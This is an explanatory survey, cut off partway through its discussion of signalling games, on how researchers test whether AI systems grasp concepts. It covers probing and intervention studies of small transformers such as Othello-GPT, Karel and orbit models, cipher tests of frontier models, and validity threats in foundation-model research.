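# Clean-room and natural-language experiments for testing whether AI systems grasp concepts

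## What is tested when we ask whether an AI system grasps a concept?

Researchers test whether an AI system grasps a concept, such as "number", "cause" or "inverse", in two main ways. In a clean-room design, they control or fully know what the system was exposed to before the test. They may train a small neural network on data made for the purpose, or give several networks a joint task that forces them to invent their own signals. In a rich-but-confounded design, they question a large system, already trained on an enormous body of text, in ordinary language. These large systems are the ones people use and argue about, but their training text is so broad and poorly documented that a right answer can have many possible confounds, which are factors other than the one under study that could produce the same result.

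Most of these systems are language models. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines the usual kind as a model that generates text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts tokens across a vast collection of text, and a procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses, often through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date, and its developer usually does not disclose the training data. Clean-room experiments usually train a model from scratch, which means starting from random weights and using only data that the experimenter has chosen.

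### What would count as grasping a concept

A concept is a category, relation or operation that one can apply to new cases and use in inference. Haiku is a concept, since a rule separates haikus from other poems, but the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is not. A system grasps a concept if it applies the concept correctly to new cases by using its defining property, rather than recall or a cue that happens to accompany it.

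It is hard to show that a system answers correctly because it grasps a concept, since experimenters can see its answers but not what causes them. They therefore look for several signs. The most obvious is that the system uses the concept correctly in cases it has not met. It should also use the concept in inference. For example, a system that grasps "inverse" can conclude that doing something and then undoing it leaves everything as it was. Its answers should hold steady when surface cues change, such as the wording, the colours or the names of the symbols. Finally, some state inside the system should correspond to the concept and cause the behaviour, so that altering only that state changes the answers in the way the concept predicts.

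People can be tested with far less. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept correctly would answer all of them correctly. Because a keystone is designed around human misunderstandings, a language model that misunderstands the concept in ways no person would may still answer every question correctly.

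The study found signs of this. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They also missed just over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, where guessing would miss half. These models are old, and the rates should not be applied to current ones, but the argument about keystones does not depend on them. A good definition is strong evidence that a student grasps a concept, but much weaker evidence that a machine does until someone has shown that the machine's errors follow the student's pattern.

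### Four tests drawn from a theory of concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) developed a more thorough set of tests based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work. Fodor set five conditions for concepts: they act as causes and effects in the mind; they apply to things in the world; they are parts of thoughts and of one another; people learn many of them; and different people share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, because few people doubt that neural networks learn, and based four tests on parts of the other conditions.

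One experiment used synthetic pictures in 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline. A "dax", for example, was a picture of smooth-edged ovals arranged horizontally. Five image-recognition networks, three pretrained and two trained from scratch, had to name the class of each picture.

The test of grounding used pairs of pictures that differed only in one defining attribute. The networks named about 98% of the pictures correctly. In a harder version, Lovering and Pavlick trained networks on pictures in which colour went with the class 99% of the time, then tested them on pictures in which it did not. The pretrained networks' accuracy fell to 75%, still far above the 5.6% expected from guessing. Colour served here as a shortcut, a cue that can give the right answer without use of the concept.

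Lovering and Pavlick next used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. A probe trained to detect "vertical" in some classes could usually detect it in classes that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was around 75% when it was trained on a single class per attribute, and higher when it was trained on many. This suggests that the model has one reusable representation of "vertical" rather than a separate one for each class. They also tried an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a model's activations or training data to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. When they erased one attribute from the activations, in most cases the probes could no longer detect that attribute but could still detect the other two.

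All of this could be true even if the network never used the information. Lovering and Pavlick therefore returned to the naming task to test causation. If a network recognises a dax partly by its ovals, erasing shape information should reduce its accuracy on shape to chance. All five networks failed this test, with accuracy on the erased attribute staying far above chance. Either the naming relied on a different part of the activations than the probe did, or the erasure was incomplete. Lovering and Pavlick could not tell which, because their method removes only linearly encoded information. They treat the four tests as necessary but not sufficient. One gap is that the tests barely cover use in inference, since the composite concepts are plain conjunctions and the networks only name pictures.

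### One concept in a small model and in a large one

The concept of an inverse operation is a convenient example because both clean-room and natural-language experiments can test it. The inverse of an operation undoes it. In a group, the inverse of an element g is the element g⁻¹ for which g ⋆ g⁻¹ = e, where ⋆ combines two elements and e is the identity, the element that changes nothing.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a string system in terms of knitting. The letters k and p stand for two stitches, and the capitals K and P undo them. Neighbouring letters that undo each other cancel, and this repeats until no more can. In kpPK, pP cancels first, leaving kK, which also cancels. Suppose an experimenter trains a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch on such strings, then has it judge whether new strings cancel to nothing.

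A system might score highly because it grasps the concept, or because it recalls test strings or near copies of them from its training set. Researchers call the second case contamination, and in a clean room they can rule it out by checking the training set. Shortcuts are harder to exclude. For example, a system could answer "yes" whenever a string has as many k's as K's and as many p's as P's. The string kpKP passes this count, but no two neighbouring letters in it cancel. The counting rule is wrong on only eight of the 256 possible four-letter strings, so it scores 97%. (Answering "no" every time would already score 89%.) A test therefore distinguishes counting from cancelling much better if it is filled with strings like kpKP than if its strings are drawn at random.

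Real experiments of this type support the worry. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on strings of reflections, in which every letter is its own inverse, so a doubled letter cancels. The task was to find which letters can begin a shortest string for the same symmetry. On strings in a standard form, the model's accuracy was close to 100%, and it still did well when the experimenters hid everything but the first five letters. Relying on the opening letters was legitimate, since the experimenters later proved that the first six always determine the answer. But strings in the standard form contain no doubled letters, so the model never had to cancel anything, and its near-perfect score doesn't show whether it grasped inverses. On random strings, which do contain doubled letters, accuracy began to fall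 at a length of five.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to combine pairs of group elements. They warn that a look-up table can pass a consistency check if its answers are all correct, so they kept some elements out of training and tested whether the networks would return such an element when it was combined with the identity. No network did so reliably. The test is severe, because a network has learned nothing about a symbol absent from its training, and it concerned the identity, not inverses. It still suggests a limit to what the knitting strings can show. A new string tests whether the model can apply the pairings k–K and p–P, but not whether it has learned anything about undoing in general. Testing that would require a new pair, such as "rotate" and "spin" in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers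 Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026), or a symbol that undoes itself, such as "flip" in the same paper.

The version of the task for a frontier model describes a cipher in English and asks for the decoder. If enc is the function that encodes a message x, the decoder dec has to satisfy dec(enc(x)) = x for every x. Suppose the cipher moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the word and then reverses the word, so that CAT becomes DCW and then WCD. The decoder has to reverse the word first and then shift the letters back. Taking these steps in the other order produces AAV. As with kpPK, the last operation has to be undone first.

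Most ciphers that testers choose are less demanding. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and by far the most common version is rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes how people in online forums use it to hide text such as puzzle hints. A model can therefore recall how to decode rot-13 instead of working it out. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, rot-13 is also its own inverse, so a model asked for a decoder could return the encoder unchanged and be right.

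Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated these causes for the simpler task of decoding single words. Accuracy fell as the shift grew and rose again near 25, where going forward takes fewer steps than going back, as expected of a system that carries out the steps and sometimes slips. Accuracy also jumped at 13, the shift that takes the most steps even in the shorter direction, which is a sign of recall. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the hidden word was, so part of its success came from guessing likely words.

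Such traces are harder to find in stronger models, and a model that gets every item right shows none. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason in steps, at first did about equally well on common and rare shifts. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) suspected in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the items were too easy. When they used less probable words, the advantage of the common shift returned. o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable words to 92% on the most probable.

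Asking a model to invert a program may not rule out recall. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, gave 15 models of modest size the code of a compression program and asked them to work out the input from the output. Models often passed the forward and backward tasks separately but failed the round trip. Maveli and colleagues argue that local pattern matching cannot solve inversion. That seems too strong for these tests, because the four compression methods are textbook ones and any large collection of code will contain their decoders.

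### Four kinds of validity

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a vocabulary for sorting these troubles. Their subject is foundation models, large models trained on broad data that serve many purposes, and their question is how a change in training affects the result. They define the effect as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a)|ψ] − E[y(∅)|ψ]

Here ψ is the training recipe, meaning everything about training that the developer can control, such as the architecture, the data and the random seeds. The treatment a is a change to that recipe, and ∅ means no change. The outcome y is whatever we measure, such as a test score, so y(a) is the score with the change and y(∅) is the score without it. E is the average over the random variation that remains between training runs. In the knitting example, a could be adding strings with cancelling pairs to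 the training data, and y could be the share of new strings that the model judges correctly. If the average is 95% with the added strings and 60% without them, τ is 35 percentage points.

For a small transformer anyone can carry out this experiment. For a frontier model hardly anyone can afford to, and researchers fall back on approximations, which König and colleagues assess for four kinds of validity:

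- Statistical validity: whether an estimate from a limited number of runs or items is reliable.
- Internal validity: whether the factor under study really caused the effect.
- External validity: whether the finding holds for systems and settings other than those tested.
- Construct validity: whether the things changed and measured are the things that the research question was about.

A proxy experiment keeps the controlled comparison but uses fewer resources for some part of it. Using a smaller model can preserve internal and statistical validity, but it puts external validity at risk. Sometimes the extrapolation works very well. One developer predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (another word for weights) from models that had used a thousandth of the computing power. But a behaviour that emerges only above a certain size cannot appear in a model below that size.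 Replacing the treatment or the outcome instead puts construct validity at risk. For example, researchers who study how models leak private data often fine-tune a finished model on that data repeatedly, although the real question concerns a single pass in pretraining, so they tend to overestimate the leakage.

Observational studies compare models that already exist, which provides evidence at full scale but leaves the comparisons confounded. For example, newer models need less computing power to reach a given score. This could be due to their architecture, but developers have also been fitting the training data more closely to the benchmarks over the same years. Few models are well documented, and an average over many model families may not hold for any one of them. Another strategy treats the documents within one training run as separate cases, but their effects interfere with one another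 because all the documents act on the same weights.

König and colleagues designed this framework to study the effects of training choices, and they expressly leave aside whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. Extending it to tests for concepts works fairly well for clean-room designs, which resemble proxy experiments but tend to replace the model, the data and the test all at once. A transformer that cancels letters is therefore doubtful evidence about frontier models, both because of its size and because cancelling letters may not be what anyone meant by grasping "inverse". The framework fits natural-language experiments less well. Someone who questions a single frontier model sees one outcome from one training recipe and has nothing to compare it with, which is less than even an observational study provides.

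### Three separate questions

The formula also helps to separate three questions that discussions of "understanding" tend to treat as one. The first is whether this kind of system can learn the concept. One network that demonstrably learns it is enough to show that it can, and the experimenter needs no control run. Showing that it can't is much harder, since a larger network or longer training might have succeeded.

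Whether this training produced the system's grasp of the concept is a question about τ. Answering it requires training the system with and without the ingredient in question.

One question is whether a particular deployed system grasps the concept. τ does not directly help answer this, because the system either grasps the concept or does not, whichever part of its training was responsible. A clean-room success is only indirect evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the deployed system would be to give the same answers without the concept. Direct evidence has to come from testing the system itself, with ciphers that cannot have appeared in its training data, the same cipher in altered wording and symbols, and interventions on its activations. The interventions require access to the weights, which the developers of most frontier models do not release.

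## What can a small model trained from scratch show?

Someone who trains a small model has its weights, its training data and the program that produced the data. With all three in hand, a researcher can exclude rival explanations for a right answer one at a time. Take the knitting strings again, in which k cancels K and p cancels P. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Write a program that generates the data. It produces strings and works out which letters cancel, so the researcher knows the right answer to every item and the reason for it.
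2. Hold out some combinations. The training set might contain plenty of cancelling k's and p's but no string in which pP sits between k and K. The model then cannot answer such strings from memory.
3. Train from random weights. This rules out earlier exposure to the concept.
4. Test on the held-out cases, and include items on which the known shortcuts fail. Strings like kpKP expose a model that only counts letters, though they do nothing about shortcuts that nobody has thought of.
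5. Probe the activations. If a probe can read which letters are still waiting for a partner, the model carries more information than its yes-or-no answer reveals.
6. Intervene. The researcher changes the activations as if one more k were waiting, and checks whether the model now requires one more K. If it does, the information is not idle.
7. Compare with controls. Running the same probe on an untrained network, or training it to read meaningless labels, shows how much a probe can achieve without help from the model. Repeating the training from other random weights shows whether the first result was a fluke.

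The experiments below each take only some of these steps, so they exclude different things.

### A robot in a grid world

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether a model can learn what instructions mean from text that never explains them. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Their version had five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 programs of six to ten instructions and trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token. No text showed the grid partway through a program. If the model's activations track the robot partway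 through, the model must have learned something about what the instructions do.

Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model succeeded 92.4% of the time in writing a program that turned every "before" grid into its "after" grid. Many of these programs were probably not new to the model, since five instructions can form only 15,625 programs of length six, and the training set may have contained most of them. But Jin and Rinard left out every program shorter than six instructions, so no training text showed the result of running only three instructions. They argue that the model could not simply recall that result.

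They then trained probes to read three facts from the activations as the model wrote each instruction: which way the robot faced, how far it had moved from its start, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The most flexible probe got the direction right in 87% to 89% of cases after one to five instructions, at least as good as its results later in the program. There were also traces of recall, as the simplest probe's accuracy on direction jumped from about 52% after five instructions to 60% after six, the length at which the training examples start.

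A high probe score doesn't show whether the model or the probe computed the answer. The model might store only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe, which is trained on the right answers, might have learned to carry them out. The usual control trains a second probe on random labels, but it can't test this possibility because random labels would also destroy the structure of the programs. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions instead. They kept the model, its activations and the programs the same, recomputed where the robot would go under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict those positions from the activations. If the activations hold only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

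In one version they swapped left and right. In the other they reassigned all five instructions, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. Accuracy on the robot's current state, averaged over the three facts, came out as follows:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
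| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings, which counts against the bare-list explanation. But the losses are small, and the larger ones are hard to interpret. Under the reassigned meanings, all five instructions affect the robot's position or direction, whereas the two marker instructions originally affected neither, so a probe working from a bare list would also do worse. Swapping left and right keeps the difficulty the same, and the loss is then only about two to six points. But a probe might do well on this version even if the model does track the robot, because the probe can often get the swapped path by reflecting the original one.

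The timing of the gaps supports Jin and Rinard. Both gaps were close to zero in the middle of training and opened only as the model began to write correct programs, whereas a fixed difference in difficulty should have produced gaps throughout. But the model's input includes the "after" grids, and only the original meanings lead to them, which may give the original probe an advantage. When Jin and Rinard blanked out those grids, the gap for the swapped meanings fell below one point, while the gap for the reassigned meanings stayed between 4 and 15 points. The model probably represents something of the robot's state, but the evidence for this is the few points of difference between probes, not the 82%.

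### Othello-GPT and the case for intervening

Even a perfect probe result doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Rinard says in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that his and Jin's results are consistent with a model that uses its internal representation of the grid to reason, but that they did not design the experiments to test this. Such a test would need to change the representation and observe the model's output.

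The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves does not directly show who owns which square. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists. The model was never given the rules or shown a board, according to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). It has 25 million parameters, and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

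Li and colleagues found that a probe could recover the whole board from the activations, but only a non-linear probe, which can do some computing of its own. The probe might therefore have been reconstructing the board itself. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, by Nanda, removed most of this doubt by showing that the board was present in a simple form. Earlier probes had tried to label each disc as black or white, but a linear probe works almost perfectly if it labels each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The same disc changes from "mine" to "yours" with every turn, so reading its colour requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

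To intervene, an experimenter shifts the activations partway through the network along the direction that the probe associates with, say, "the disc on D5 is mine". If the model uses this information, its next move should be legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it was given has not changed. Li and colleagues found that the model did respond this way. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, repeated the experiment with linear probes and could almost perfectly steer the model to moves that were legal on the edited board. This is stronger evidence than Jin and Rinard's. Lovering and Pavlick looked for this kind of evidence in their image networks but did not find it.

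Researchers still disagree about what Othello-GPT learned. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises the earlier view, that the model first updates its board and then uses it to choose a legal move. In 2024 *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reported that the model computes the board with many separate rules, each confined to a small part of it. For example, if a disc has just landed on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a rule might mark B4 and C4 as flipped. The post's best guess was that no single compact algorithm runs alongside these rules, but it could not rule one out. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the board model. They trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them reached up to 99% accuracy in a test of whether the board layout can be recovered, and that they had learned very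 similar board features.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Yuan and Søgaard show that the model contains information about the board. The heuristics account accepts this, since its rules are rules for computing the board, but the two sides disagree about how the model arrives at that information. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested that a large set of local rules may be close to the best that a network of this type can do, which is plausible because a transformer has a fixed number of layers for its computation. Local rules count as a grasp of the game's rule to the extent that together they amount to it. They would fall short if they matched it on common boards but not on rare ones, and an average accuracy of 99% does little to rule this out.

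### Whether a model reuses what it has learned

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, think that probes are the wrong tool for settling this dispute. Many different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations, and a probe cannot show which of them the model relies on. They propose studying how the model learns something new. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar task that depends on the Othello board, someone who grasps the board should generalise from one board to another.

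Their simplest test uses a walker on a line of five squares, starting at square 1. The model trains on long sequences of the steps R (right), L (left) and "stay". The sequences R and RRL both end on square 2. The experimenters give each square a label of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and look at the labels it assigns to other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. A model that organises sequences by where the walker ends up should give R and RRL the same label every time, whatever the label is, and should often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Two quantities measure this:

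R-IB = E[ 1(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here x and x′ are two sequences, φ(x) is the true state that x leads to, and m(x) is the label that the fine-tuned model gives x. The term 1(m(x), m(x′)) equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise, and E averages over pairs of sequences and over labellings. R-IB is high if the model tends to give the same label to sequences that lead to the same state, and D-IB is high if it tends to give different labels to sequences that lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

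On the five squares, the transformer's preferred next step was always legal, yet it scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. In Othello, 99.9% of its preferred moves were legal, and it scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. It distinguished two boards less well when they allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than when they did not (0.63). Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. This fits their training, which rewarded only working out legal moves.

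Their own figures complicate the conclusion. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84 in Othello, so learning the game brought no benefit on these measures. But when asked which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer trained on Othello reached 96% and the untrained one 75%. Training had evidently taught the model something about the board that it could use in a new task. The two measures seem to miss part of this, at least with 100 examples per labelling.

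### From orbits to Newton's law

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues replays an episode from the history of science. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which gave excellent predictions. Isaac Newton explained them by a force between the sun and the planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to problems far removed from predicting orbits. The question is whether a model trained only to predict orbits makes the same step.

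Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, from solar systems with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to continue them. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (an R² above 0.9999). A planet moves little from one observation to the next, so a high score is easier to get than it sounds. But even a hundred steps ahead, the model's squared error was only about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

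They then fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force for 1% of the observations in our solar system. Its estimates for the rest were poor. In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, they ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the model's estimates. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a control, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's estimates all five times, so neither the search nor the number of examples caused the model's failure.

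It is less clear why the model failed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. A transformer has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it had learned this layout only roughly. The best linear estimate of position from its token representations had an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't accurately compute the distance r or 1/r².

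Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on a simplified version of the problem, using plain numbers instead of bins and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

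The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position as a vector and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that sees the last two positions already has the first two terms, and the acceleration is the only thing left to compute. Liu and colleagues showed that an ordinary transformer can represent a Newtonian force, which answers any claim that it can't. But they got this result by closing off the alternative. This is a general limit of the clean-room design: the researcher builds a world in which the concept is the obvious solution, and then finds the concept. The Keplerian model also predicted orbits more accurately, so a researcher who went by predictions alone would have preferred it.

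The two studies differed in setup and in what they tested, so their results do not quite contradict each other. Liu and colleagues kept the sun's gravitational pull the same in every simulated system, so their models never had to infer a mass, and they tested whether the force could be read from the activations. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model would use the force when learning a new task. As far as these results show, a network might pass the first test and fail the second.

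Vafa and colleagues also tested three frontier models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the rest. Most estimates were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

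These failures don't establish that the models lack the concept of gravitational force. The prompt labelled the numbers "outcomes" without identifying them as forces. Within one solar system the masses are fixed, so the force depends only on distance, and the exercise is easy for anyone who guesses what the numbers are. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, multiplying either of the two known values shown by the square of the planet's distance from the sun at that point gives about 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing value there. A model with a good grasp of Newton's law could still fail to try this method, or could try it and make an error somewhere in 440 divisions. The small-model experiment included a control with true masses and positions that separated such causes. The frontier test had no equivalent, so its failures are much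 harder to interpret. Newer models have also replaced the three that Vafa and colleagues tested.

### When a test finds nothing

Negative results are hard to interpret in small models too. In the study of finite groups by Kvinge and colleagues, for example, some concepts showed up in the networks but one did not. The networks learned to combine pairs of elements in groups such as the whole numbers from 0 to 99 under addition, where the count starts again at 0 after 99. They trained on 80% of the 10,000 pairs in that group.

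The networks showed several signs of commutativity, the rule that a ⋆ b = b ⋆ a. During training, they began giving the same answer to 3 + 9 and 9 + 3 sooner than to 3 + 9 and 5 + 7, although all these sums equal 12. Their activations were also more alike for swapped pairs than for other pairs with equal answers. Transformers have an advantage here because they represent an element in much the same way in either position. Kvinge and colleagues consider each sign weak evidence but find the combination suggestive.

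They also looked for subgroups, smaller sets of elements that form their own group, such as the even numbers among those from 0 to 99. A linear probe could usually tell whether both elements of a pair belonged to a given subgroup, and was more accurate than for a random set of the same size. This comparison matters because a probe can learn to recognise almost any set of elements if the activations still encode which elements were the inputs. The result varied between runs. For one group of 120 elements, the probe detected the subgroup in networks that had needed more than 100 passes through the data to master the task, but not in networks that had mastered it within 20 to 50.

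The tests found no sign that the networks had learned the concept of an identity element. Accuracy on pairs that include the identity rose in step with accuracy on all other pairs, so there was no point at which the networks seemed to discover that combining an element with the identity leaves it unchanged. As described earlier, they also could not apply the identity to unseen elements. Kvinge and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the networks failed to learn the concept or the tests failed to detect it.

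There are good reasons to take the second possibility seriously. The identity occurs in only 199 of the 10,000 pairs, so a special rule for it would help a network very little. A network that has learned to add may not need one, since adding 0 is just another addition. It would then handle the identity correctly without treating it as special, and the test can detect only special treatment. Kvinge and colleagues also didn't know how the concept would appear in the activations, so they didn't search for it there. They found subgroups only by probing the activations, because accuracy on pairs within a subgroup also rose in step with overall accuracy. Even a probe can miss a representation if it targets the wrong features, as happened when linear probes for black and white discs missed the board represented in Othello-GPT.

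A failed search for a concept would be stronger evidence of its absence if the same test had first found the concept in a network known to have it. With a small model, it is practical to build or train a network that treats the identity as a special case and check that the test detects this.

### What working small is for

All these experiments use tiny models and artificial worlds. This is the most obvious objection to them, but people who work on small models say the simplicity is deliberate. Gregor Mendel similarly studied heredity in peas because he could isolate their traits, cross the plants and count the results. Jin and Rinard give similar reasons for training from scratch. It lets them test rival explanations rigorously and watch a representation develop.

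For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% were correct. Over the next quarter the programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter accuracy climbed above 90%, while variety hardly changed. Probe accuracy rose with program accuracy, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90 in the second half of training. So the model learned the form of the programs well before it could write ones that worked, and the signs of an internal robot state grew as more of its programs worked. Training took about eight days on a single graphics processor. Nobody outside the developer can track a frontier model's training this way.

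Full control has a drawback that a larger budget would not remove. A model trained in a closed world has few or no other concepts to combine with a new one in inference. Othello-GPT can use its board representation only to produce moves. The orbit model's training data included no tides or falling objects, so it had no opportunity to learn that one force governs these as well as orbits, which is much of what makes Newton's concept valuable. A positive result from such a model therefore concerns a thin version of the concept: the network can learn to represent a property, apply it to new cases and, where someone has intervened successfully, rely on it.

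## What can agents that must invent their own symbols show?

Jin and Rinard's model and Othello-GPT both learned from symbols to which people had already assigned meanings, such as "turn left" or the square D3. An invented symbol channel is a set of signals with no prior meaning, which agents must learn to use to communicate in order to solve a task. The agents therefore can't copy the signals' meanings from anyone.

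The usual task is a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1969. One round has four steps:

1. A sender, usually a small neural network, sees an object, such as a red circle.
2. It sends a message made of symbols from a fixed list.
3. A receiver, usually another network, uses the message to choose an object.
4. If the choice is right, both agents get a reward, and the training procedure makes the message and the choice more likely next time.

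At first the sender's messages are random and the receiver guesses. Some guesses are right by luck, and training reinforces them. Over many rounds, this can produce a convention.

In a referential game, the receiver picks the object from several candidates, while in a reconstruction game it must produce the object from the message alone. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) places both games on one scale, because a referential game whose candidates include every possible object is a reconstruction game. How much a success shows depends heavily on which version the agents played.

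### Nine objects and two codes

Suppose a world contains only circles, squares and triangles, each in red, green or blue, and every message has two letters. Here are two codes that the agents might arrive at:

| | Systematic code: circle | square | triangle | Arbitrary code: circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | ba | bi | bu | gu | gi | di |
| Green | da | di | du | bi | du | da |
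| Blue | ga | gi | gu | bu | ba | ga |

In the systematic code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The arbitrary code uses the same nine messages, but as unrelated names for the objects. Both codes work perfectly for agents that have learned all nine objects.

Suppose the experimenter holds out the red circle, the green square and the blue triangle. With the systematic code, the agents can communicate about all three. For the red circle, the sender can send "ba" and the receiver can decode it, because both have used b for red with the red square and red triangle, and a for circle with the green and blue circles. With the arbitrary code, the six known messages don't help the agents work out the other three. Even if both agents reserve the three unused messages for the new objects, there are six ways to match them up, so the agents will agree on one object in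 three on average, which is no better than guessing.

The systematic code has limits too. It has no letter for yellow, and if the agents had trained only on the red circle, the green square and the blue triangle, they could not tell whether the first letter stood for colour or for shape. To work that out, they need to see each colour with several shapes.

A referential game can hide the difference between the codes. If the receiver has to choose between a red circle it has never seen and three familiar objects, it can pick the circle just because the message is unfamiliar. This shortcut works even with the arbitrary code.

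The standard measure of how systematic a code is, topographic similarity, is the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among messages:

topsim = ρ( d(x, x′), d(m, m′) )

Here x and x′ are two objects, and m and m′ are their messages. In this example, d(x, x′) is the number of attributes in which the objects differ, and d(m, m′) is the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of objects. It is 1 if the two distances always rise together and 0 if they show no such tendency. For four pairs, the distances are:

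| Pair | Meanings | Systematic code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 (ba, bi) | 1 (gu, gi) |
| Red circle, green circle | 1 | 1 (ba, da) | 2 (gu, bi) |
| Red circle, green square | 2 | 2 (ba, di) | 1 (gu, du) |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 (ba, gi) | 2 (gu, ba) |

The correlation is 1 for the systematic code and 0 for the arbitrary one, both over these pairs and over all 36 pairs.

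### Agents that communicate about noise

In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had two neural network agents play a referential game with photographs. Both agents saw the same two pictures, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and the sender used a single symbol to tell the receiver which one was the target. In a harder version, the receiver saw a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should have forced the agents to communicate about kinds of things instead of details of one picture.

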